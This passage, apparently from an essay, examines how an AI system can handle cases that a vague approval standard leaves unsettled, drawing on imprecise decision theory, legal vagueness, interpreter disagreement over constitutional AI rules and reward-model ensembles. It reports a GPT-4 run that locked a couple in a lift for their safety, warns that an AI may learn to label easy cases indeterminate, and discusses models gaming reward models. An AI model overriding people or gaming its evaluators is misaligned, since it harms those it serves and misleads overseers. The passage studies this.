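The other reply is to remember past choices. Williams imagines a scoreboard that initially lists every precisification. Whenever a person acts, they cross off the ones that would have recommended something else. When the authority swaps A for B, it crosses off E1 and E2. That leaves only the evaluator E3, who rejects swapping B for A−. This works even if the second offer is unexpected.

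But this method lets the first decision strongly affect later ones. E1 and E2 fit the definition as well as they did before, but they lose all influence only because the authority happened to act on E3's view first. The method also needs a reliable memory, because if an AI system handles the two swaps in separate conversations with no shared record, each copy starts with a full scoreboard. A supplier who would save money by leaving out the pumping station could exploit this by making the offers separately.

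Williams leaves open whether crossing off E1 and E2 is mere bookkeeping or a real change of mind. The question matters in a puzzle he credits to Elga. Suppose someone offers Alpha a payment worth 1 unit to wait a few minutes before deciding whether to invest. He loses nothing by waiting, so he should accept. But Alpha knows he will later choose at random. If he is Omega, investing now is worth 100 and waiting is worth only 56, because he may end up refusing. If he isn't Omega, refusing now is worth −90 and waiting −94. Waiting is best on neither precisification, so Caprice seems to forbid it.

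One solution is for Alpha to decide now what he will do after the wait. Williams is more attracted to another, on which Alpha's later choice will be a genuine judgement about what is rational. Alpha should then expect to invest on the precisification where he is Omega, because reason will require it, and to refuse on the other, so waiting is best on both. The river authority faces a simpler version of the problem whenever it considers postponing a decision, and it is probably enough for it to record in advance which plan it will adopt if nothing changes.

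### When small steps need everyone's consent

The authority could also refuse any change that isn't an improvement for every evaluator. It would then have kept plan A at the start, since E1 and E2 oppose the swap to B. But it would also have kept plan B if it had started there, and it would miss some packages that everyone wants.

*A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2019) illustrates the drawback with an example based on Elga's. Someone with no idea whether a statement is true is offered two bets, one after the other. One bet loses 10 if the statement is true and wins 15 if it is false, and the other has these payoffs swapped. Together the bets guarantee a gain of 5, but a person who judges each by its worst outcome refuses both. In the river basin, an irrigation project might be worth 15 to E1 and −10 to E3, and a compensation scheme −10 to E1 and 15 to E3. If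 each evaluator's values for the two proposals can be added, both evaluators want the pair, but neither proposal gets unanimous support alone.

Bradley describes several ways to avoid refusing both bets. A person who judges by worst outcomes but reasons backwards from the last choice will take the first bet because he foresees that he will then take the second. He could also reject any sequence that no single probability function recommends, or stick with one function for both choices. On Rinard's theory, each refusal is indeterminate, but refusing both bets is determinately impermissible because no function supports both refusals together.

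Bradley argues that all of these replies except backward reasoning about worst outcomes forbid too much. For example, if an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions, many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue", because they prefer known odds. For someone maximizing expected winnings, the first preference makes sense only if the chance of blue is below one third, and the second only if it is above one third. No single probability function supports both preferences, so the theories that require a single function to support the whole sequence of choices rule out this kind of caution, which is one of the main reasons for having imprecise probabilities.

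The same objection matters for fairness. Suppose the authority manages two similar valleys and uses plan A in one and plan B in the other. E1 would use A in both and E3 would use B in both, so neither ranks the mixed policy first. A theory that makes the authority follow one evaluator throughout would forbid the mixed policy. But the authority may reasonably want to give each evaluator some of what she wants, and there is no available alternative that every evaluator prefers. It would be enough for the authority to avoid sequences of choices that, like the swap from A to A−, end in a result that every evaluator ranks below another it could have had.

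### Telling the user that the answer is indeterminate

Instead of choosing, the AI could report that the definition doesn't settle the matter. As a statement, this has a clear advantage over "plan A is approved" and "plan A is not approved". Williams models assertion by giving 1 point for saying something true and −1 for saying something false. "Plan A is approved" scores 1 on E1 and E2 and −1 on E3, and its denial scores the reverse. Caprice permits either statement, and Randomize would have a system say "plan A is approved" about two thirds of the time. Under either rule, two farmers who asked the same question could get opposite answers.

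Williams considers only affirming and denying, but a system could also answer "It is indeterminate whether plan A is approved." If the set of evaluators is exact, this answer is true on all three, so it scores 1 on each. A system that can give this answer has no reason to draw lots over what to say, even if the authority later has to do so to decide how to act.

A user who reads "indeterminate" may think that more research would help, so the AI should report what the evaluators concluded. If they are split, it should say that E1 and E2 support plan A and E3 opposes it, and give their reasons. If a single commissioner is silent, it should say that she considered the plan and reached no verdict, which avoids the dispute about whether a statement can be neither true nor false. "Either A or B is approved" is correct but may lead the user to ask which one, the question Braun and Sider warned about.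 The AI should also say that everyone rejects plan D, since otherwise all the plans may look equally doubtful.

A report is also an output that the evaluators can judge. Suppose the commissioner has a month before she must adopt a plan, and the AI gives her a report with plans A and B and an account of the disagreement. E1 and E3 rejected withholding every plan because it left the basin without one, but they may well accept a report that leads to a choice within the month. If E2 accepts it too, the report is determinately approved and the deadlock is over. Adding a suitable report to the list of options may resolve many apparent deadlocks.

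In other cases the report is no better than withholding the output. If a flood will arrive in an hour and the AI controls the dam gates, reporting that "the standard does not settle this" leaves the gates where they are, and the evaluators will judge that gate position as they would any other. The report is also inadequate if the recipient has no right to choose, as when a contractor asks which farms to flood. Sometimes an honest explanation would also reveal information that the authority is still deciding whether to withhold. For example, an AI can't fully explain a disagreement about publishing a dam's weak points without revealing them.

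An AI can also report indeterminacy too often. In the compensation series, 25 of the 101 plans are indeterminate, and a real plan might contain hundreds of such choices. A commissioner who receives that many reports will probably start approving them without reading them, which brings back the problem of actual approval. If a developer penalizes an AI for wrong verdicts but not for reports of indeterminacy, the AI may learn to call easy cases indeterminate. The authority could check for this by including some plans that all the evaluators clearly approve or reject. Plan W is a harder case, because it is indeterminate whether W is determinately approved. The AI would claim too much if it reported that W is indeterminate, so it should say that W's status depends on how long "a few hours" may last.

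When a report isn't enough, the authority needs a fallback, which it can ask the evaluators about in advance. People who disagree about every plan may still agree on a procedure, as E1, E2 and E3 would if they all approved the coin toss. If they also disagree about the fallback, the authority will have to choose one without their unanimous support.

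## How do courts and learning algorithms decide unsettled cases?

A court can't normally refuse to rule because the law is unclear. Brannon (2023), in *Statutory Interpretation*, a guide for the US Congress, cites the Supreme Court's statement in *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821) that it must decide a case brought before it, whatever the doubts. Judges occasionally ask whether there are exceptions. In a 2017 hearing, Justice Samuel Alito called one provision "gibberish" and asked whether the court should at some point say that a provision means nothing and has no effect.

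The ruling must also be definite. A contract is valid or invalid and a defendant is guilty or not guilty, even if the facts are a matter of degree. In *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, Endicott (1997) calls this practice juridical bivalence.

A judge finds a verdict if the law already required it, and makes one if the law left the question open. The difference matters to the losing side because someone convicted under a verdict the judge made could not have worked out beforehand that he was breaking the law.

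### Legal rules for cases of doubt

The burden of proof determines who loses if a claim remains unproved. In a criminal trial the prosecution normally bears it, so the defendant goes free if the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt. This rule applies to doubt about facts, where there is a truth that the court has failed to establish. Some legal philosophers apply the same idea to doubt about the law. Endicott attributes to David Lyons the view that a plaintiff must lose if they can't establish that the defendant has a legal obligation. On this view, unclear law always favours the defendant.

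A burden of proof would settle plan A immediately, but the result would depend on who bore it. The authority would withhold the plan if supporters had to show that every evaluator approves it, and would release it if opponents had to show that every evaluator rejects it.

Lenity is the rule that courts resolve doubt about the meaning of a criminal law in favour of the accused. Endicott's main example is a British law that gives the police powers over raves, which it defines partly as events where the music is likely to cause "serious distress" to local people. Under a strict reading, only concerts that are clearly likely to cause such distress count as raves. Lenity is well justified in criminal law because people deserve a warning before the state punishes them. It is harder to apply to the river basin, where nobody is accused. Plan A harms flooded farms, but withholding every plan harms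 people who need irrigation.

Courts can also reject a vague law instead of applying it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the American doctrine of void for vagueness, under which a law must be clear enough to guide behaviour and prevent arbitrary enforcement. In 1971 the Supreme Court used it to strike down a Cincinnati ordinance that banned "annoying" assemblies, without needing to decide which assemblies were annoying. Similarly, if a definition left most plans indeterminate, an authority could send it back to whoever wrote it.

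But lawmakers can't replace every vague law with a precise one. Endicott points out that a decibel limit would ban some harmless concerts and allow some distressing ones. Precise rules have doubtful cases too. An Ontario regulation forbids taking a bullfrog unless its tibia, or shin bone, is at least five centimetres long, but it's unclear whether someone may take a frog with one tibia above the limit and one below.

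Precedent is the practice of following earlier rulings. It extends the first court's answer to later cases, but doesn't help that court reach its answer. If the court convicts the organiser of a concert, later courts should convict the organisers of louder concerts that are otherwise similar. If it acquits him, they should acquit the organisers of quieter ones. Each ruling narrows the undecided range, even if nobody has discovered anything about what "serious distress" meant all along.

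### Endicott and Dworkin on right answers

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that judges rarely need to invent verdicts, because even hard cases usually have right answers. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom later sues to enforce it. The community is divided over whether signing on a Sunday makes it sacrilegious. If the contract is valid, the judge has a duty to enforce it, and if it isn't, she has a duty not to. Lawyers talk as if one of these must be true, even when they can't agree which. Dworkin compares this to the question of whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, which has an answer although historians are uncertain about it.

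Dworkin distinguishes two ways of denying that Tom's case has a right answer. On the first, some contracts belong to a third category, "inchoate", and the law lets judges choose whether to enforce them. Dworkin replies that lawyers use the concept of validity precisely to rule out such a category. On the second, there is no third category, but sometimes it is neither true that a contract is valid nor true that it is invalid. The judge then has a choice only because the law doesn't settle the case.

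Vague words seem to support the second view. As Endicott reports, Dworkin answered that a legal system can adopt a further rule, such as treating a contract as not sacrilegious unless it is true that it is sacrilegious. Borderline contracts would then be valid. This rule resembles an instruction to withhold every plan that isn't determinately approved. That instruction works for the river basin as long as E1, E2 and E3 are exactly the admissible evaluators.

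Joseph Raz objected that there is no sharp line between clearly sacrilegious contracts and borderline ones. Dworkin replied that if "this contract is sacrilegious" is neither true nor false, then it is not true, so the further rule always gives a result. Endicott thinks Dworkin wrongly treats "neither true nor false" as a definite third status. He would say only that it is unclear whether the contract is sacrilegious, and it may also be unclear whether it is unclear. Similarly, there was no last moment at which Apollo 11 was in the Earth's atmosphere, but the spacecraft didn't pass through a region that was neither inside the atmosphere nor outside it. An instruction to withhold whatever isn't determinately approved has the same problem with plan W, because it is indeterminate whether W is determinately approved.

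Endicott (2000) argues in *Vagueness in law* that vague laws leave people's rights and obligations indeterminate in many cases. His earlier thesis tests Dworkin's theory with a thought experiment about Hercules, Dworkin's imaginary judge of unlimited ability, who looks for the interpretation of the law that best fits the community's legal history and shows it in the best light. Endicott brings a million concert organisers before Hercules, each of whom played the same music imperceptibly more quietly than the one before. The first tormented all of Shropshire with it, and the last played it on his Walkman. Hercules has to convict the first and acquit the last, so somewhere in the series he must convict one organiser and acquit the next, although they did practically the same thing.

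Hercules needs a principle that justifies treating those two organisers differently, and Endicott argues that he won't find one. He can consider strict construction, the protection of liberty and similarities with the law of nuisance, but these are all vague too. He could draw a sharp line by convicting every organiser up to the last concert that a certain proportion of residents found distressing, but a chance difference in the residents' reactions doesn't justify convicting one organiser and acquitting the other.

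Dworkin later suggested that the need for a decision is itself a reason to think the law supplies one. Endicott replies that a decision for either side would meet that need, so it can't show that the law favours one of them. This seems right, but it doesn't refute Dworkin's further claim that cases without a right answer are very rare in a mature legal system. The million raves show only that some such cases exist, as Endicott accepts, so Tom's contract might still have a right answer. Endicott's conclusion also requires him to reject epistemicism, on which there is a quietest rave that nobody can identify.

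In the thought experiment, even Hercules, an idealized evaluator with as much skill and time as anyone could want, has to draw a line without a reason for putting it where he does. Better reasoning may therefore not explain why the water commissioner stops approving at P40 instead of P41.

The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen compared a legal rule to a frame that limits a judge's choice when she has to give a verdict. He held that a court applies the rule if it chooses any of the possibilities inside the frame. Endicott constructs a version for vague words, in which the possibilities are the admissible ways of making the word precise. On this version, the river authority would be free to follow any admissible evaluator. Endicott objects that the frame has no sharp edge, so it can be unclear whether the law permitted the court's choice.

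He concludes that judges have a duty to resolve disputes that is separate from their duty to apply the law. This duty requires them to give a verdict but doesn't determine which one. He still doesn't want judges to toss coins, because a judge who sees only one of the million cases may never be sure that no legal or moral reason settles it, so she should keep looking for one. An authority that wants to draw lots between plans should also keep looking for reasons, unless it already knows that its evaluators have finished thinking and still disagree, as in the river basin example.

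### How often interpreters disagree about an AI's rules

AI developers also write rules in ordinary language. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a model criticises and compares answers using written principles, and its judgements become training data for another model. A principle with several readings can therefore train a model in several directions. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4 was given Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm, and asked to run a lift during an epidemic. It chose to lock a couple inside for their own safety.

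To measure such ambiguity, He and colleagues assembled panels of "reasonable interpreters". The first panel contained five open language models. Each model read a user's request and a chatbot's reply, then gave a yes-or-no judgment on whether the reply complied with a rule. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, and the 56 rules came from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023.

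They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the panel says yes, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy measures how divided a panel is, not whether most of its members approve or reject. It is 0 for a unanimous panel and 1 for an evenly divided one. With five judges, a four-to-one vote gives 0.72 and a three-to-two vote gives 0.97. In the river basin, plans A and B both have an entropy of 0.92, although most evaluators approve A and most reject B. Plans C and D both have an entropy of 0, although every evaluator approves C and rejects D.

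For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One requires the reply to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with either subject, so the models may have disagreed about whether a reply that doesn't mention equality complies with a rule about equality. Like the three judges in Zhang and colleagues' study, the models may also have made mistakes, and these figures don't separate mistakes from different readings of the rules.

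### Telling the interpreters how to read

Courts often limit disagreement by using canons of construction, presumptions about how to read a law. He et al. adapted 12 of these canons into instructions for model judges. For example, the "narrow" instruction tells a judge to consider only the ordinary meaning of the words, while the "broad" one tells it to consider what the rule was supposed to achieve. They chose the five rules that had divided the models most and tested each instruction on 5,000 conversations. For all five rules, average entropy was highest or nearly highest when the judges received no instruction.

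Even without an instruction, all five judge models tended towards the broad reading in cases where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite answers, although the tendency varied from rule to rule.

No single instruction worked best everywhere. For each instruction, He and colleagues compared the reduction in entropy on conversations where the judges had disagreed with the increase on conversations where they had agreed. On the rule about humanity's benefit, the reduction was larger for only one of the 12 instructions. But this comparison gives the two groups of conversations equal weight, however many each contains. Since the judges disagreed about most conversations under this rule, an instruction could do badly on this measure and still lower the average entropy across all conversations.

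Entropy can rise when the set of permitted readings gets smaller, although he and colleagues suggest that it can't. Plan A has an entropy of 0.92 with all three evaluators, but if the authority drops E2, the remaining two are evenly split and the entropy rises to 1. Removing evaluators can't turn a unanimous verdict into a split one, as long as at least one evaluator remains.

### Rewriting the rules

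The second experiment changed the rules instead of the interpreters. The panel was a single model that judged each conversation 12 times, once under each instruction. He and colleagues had a smaller model rewrite the five rules that produced the most disagreement, using two methods. In one, they showed it three difficult conversations, generated ten rewrites per round and kept the one with the lowest entropy. In the other, they trained it by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for agreement among the interpreters and 20% for staying close to the original wording.

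The table shows the best rewrites that most human annotators thought kept the original meaning. The entropies are averages over 5,000 conversations that the researchers did not use for rewriting.

| What the original rule requires of a reply | Entropy before | What the rewritten rule requires | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
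| respect privacy, property and similar rights | 0.345 | not infringe them | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | contain nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.016 |

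If one of the 12 interpreters dissented in every conversation, the average would be 0.413. An average of 0.033 corresponds to one dissenter in about 8% of conversations.

The first three rewrites changed a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. If a user asks a chatbot for a soup recipe and gets one, it is debatable whether the recipe "opposes" torture, but the recipe plainly doesn't promote torture. The interpreters probably agreed more often because the new rules are easier to apply to conversations about unrelated subjects.

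### Did the rewriting find the right reading?

As He and colleagues acknowledge, low entropy doesn't show that interpreters have found what the rule's author meant, because they could all agree on something else. In an extreme case, the first rewriting method turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every reply contain an original song or rhyme promoting safety and good behaviour. Interpreters can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but this has little to do with the survival of humanity. Rewrites by this method failed the human check, in which seven annotators judged whether the meaning had changed substantially.

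Passing the human check isn't enough either. For the rule about torture, the annotators accepted the version in the table, which forbids replies that promote or condone torture. They also accepted a version from a differently trained rewriting model, which says a reply must "explicitly condemn" it. The soup recipe complies with the first version but, read literally, breaks the second. If both versions preserve the original meaning, the original rule didn't settle whether the recipe complies, and whoever adopts one version decides a question the rule's author left open.

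A developer can legitimately rewrite an unclear principle, just as legislatures amend unclear laws. But it should treat the new wording as a new decision and ask whether that decision is good, instead of citing the interpreters' agreement as evidence that the wording is correct. It could begin by checking whether the rewritten principle gives the intended answer in cases that were clear before.

He and colleagues write that entropy among reasonable interpreters approximates "aleatoric" uncertainty, the kind that more information doesn't remove. But in *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, a summary of the work, Nadeem, He and colleagues call what they measure "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Rewriting imposes an answer if the uncertainty is aleatoric, but there may have been an answer to find if it is epistemic. Entropy can't distinguish the two,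 because an ignorant panel and a split panel can produce the same number.

### Learners that answer only where every hypothesis agrees

In machine learning, an unsettled case can have a definite answer that the learner doesn't know. Suppose an evaluator approves every output that reaches a certain score and rejects the rest, but the learner doesn't know the passing score. It has seen her approve outputs scoring 70 and above and reject outputs scoring 55 and below. If scores are whole numbers, the passing score could be anything from 56 to 70, so 15 hypotheses fit the data.

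A cautious learner keeps all 15 hypotheses. It approves an output that passes under every hypothesis, rejects one that fails under every hypothesis, and otherwise abstains. So it approves scores of 70 and above, rejects scores of 55 and below, and abstains from 56 to 69. An output scoring 60, for example, passes under five hypotheses and fails under ten.

This is consensus abstention, which has the same structure as supervaluationism, with hypotheses in place of evaluators. The hypotheses can all agree on a compound statement even when they disagree about its parts. For example, they may disagree about whether an output scoring 60 is approved but all agree that if it is, an output scoring 65 is too.

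In *Knows What It Knows* (2008), Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh studied learners that must either answer accurately or say "I don't know" and then see the correct answer. In the example, every "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner can say it at most 14 times. If the learner can choose which scores to ask about, it needs only four questions, because each can eliminate about half of the remaining hypotheses.

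*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, analyses a learner that answers only when all its remaining hypotheses agree. Such a learner sometimes gives no answer, but it never gives a wrong one, provided that the correct hypothesis is among those it started with and the data contain no errors.

The learner can err if either condition fails. If the evaluator also rejects a few high-scoring outputs because they are rude, none of the 15 hypotheses is correct, and the learner will confidently approve a rude output that scores 80. If someone records a rejection of 63 as an approval, the learner eliminates every passing score above 63, including the true one.

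Developers of language models have a similar problem with reward models, which learn from human ratings to predict how people would rate new outputs. Many different reward models can fit the same ratings. Nobody can list them all, so developers sometimes train several, called an ensemble, and compare their predictions. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) tested cautious ways of combining the predictions, including using the lowest one, and found that they made it harder for a language model to get high scores for outputs that weren't better. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it, because their members often made the same mistakes.

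Agreement in a small ensemble is also weaker evidence than agreement among all the hypotheses that fit the data. If an ensemble contains only the passing scores from 60 to 64, its members all approve an output scoring 66. But the true passing score may be 69, which fits the data equally well.

Strict consensus can make a system abstain very often. A developer who accepted a judgement only when all five of He and colleagues' models agreed would have had no judgement in most conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. Fixed instructions and rewritten rules would reduce abstentions, but some of the new answers might be no better justified than the song rule.

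### When more data does not close the gap

The evaluator in the example already has a passing score, and the learner abstains only because it does not know what that score is. More of her verdicts will help the learner find it. If the learner sees verdicts on n scores chosen uniformly at random from 0 to 100, the range in which it abstains will average about 200/(n + 1) points wide, unless the passing score is close to either end. That is about 18 points after 10 verdicts and 2 points after 100.

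A split among admissible evaluators doesn't shrink in this way. Suppose E1's passing score is 58, E2's is 62 and E3's is 66. However many verdicts the learner sees, E1 will approve an output scoring 60 and E3 will reject it. A learner that assumes a single passing score will soon have no hypotheses left. If it sees E1 approve a 60 and E3 reject a 64, for example, the passing score would have to be both 60 or lower and 65 or higher. "Every remaining hypothesis approves this output" is then trivially true of every output, as it was for an authority with no admissible evaluators.

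In practice, developers let their learners treat some verdicts as errors. A learner that minimises errors and sees equally many verdicts from each evaluator will set its threshold at 62, E2's passing score, because that is where the majority changes from rejecting to approving. It will then classify every output and appear to have resolved its uncertainty, but it will be applying majority rule, which nobody chose.

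The developer can avoid this by learning each evaluator's passing score separately. Suppose the learner has found E2's passing score exactly and knows that E1's is between 57 and 59 and E3's is between 65 and 67. There are then different reasons to abstain:

| Score | What the learner knows | Would more verdicts help? |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | E1 and E2 approve, E3 unknown | yes, the output may turn out to be determinately approved |
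| 62 | E1 and E2 approve, E3 rejects | no, the evaluators are split |
| 58 | E2 and E3 reject, E1 unknown | only to tell a split from determinate disapproval |

A system that reported only "I don't know" in all three cases would hide this difference. It would also encourage the authority to collect more verdicts on an output scoring 62, where more verdicts can't help.

Cases can also stay unsettled if an evaluator has no verdict on them, say on outputs scoring between 60 and 64, because the learner will never see one. The "knows what it knows" framework, however, assumes that the learner always receives an answer. Epistemicists might compare vagueness to a passing score that the learner can never discover.

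A learner can also close the gap as courts do. Suppose it refers each case on which it abstains to the official on duty and adds her answer to its data. After at most 14 answers it will have a single passing score, and its record will look the same as if it had discovered one evaluator's passing score. To check whether it had, the authority could repeat the process with officials who follow different admissible evaluators. If they all lead to the same passing score, the definition probably settled it already. If one leads to 58 and another to 66, the officials decided the cases in between.
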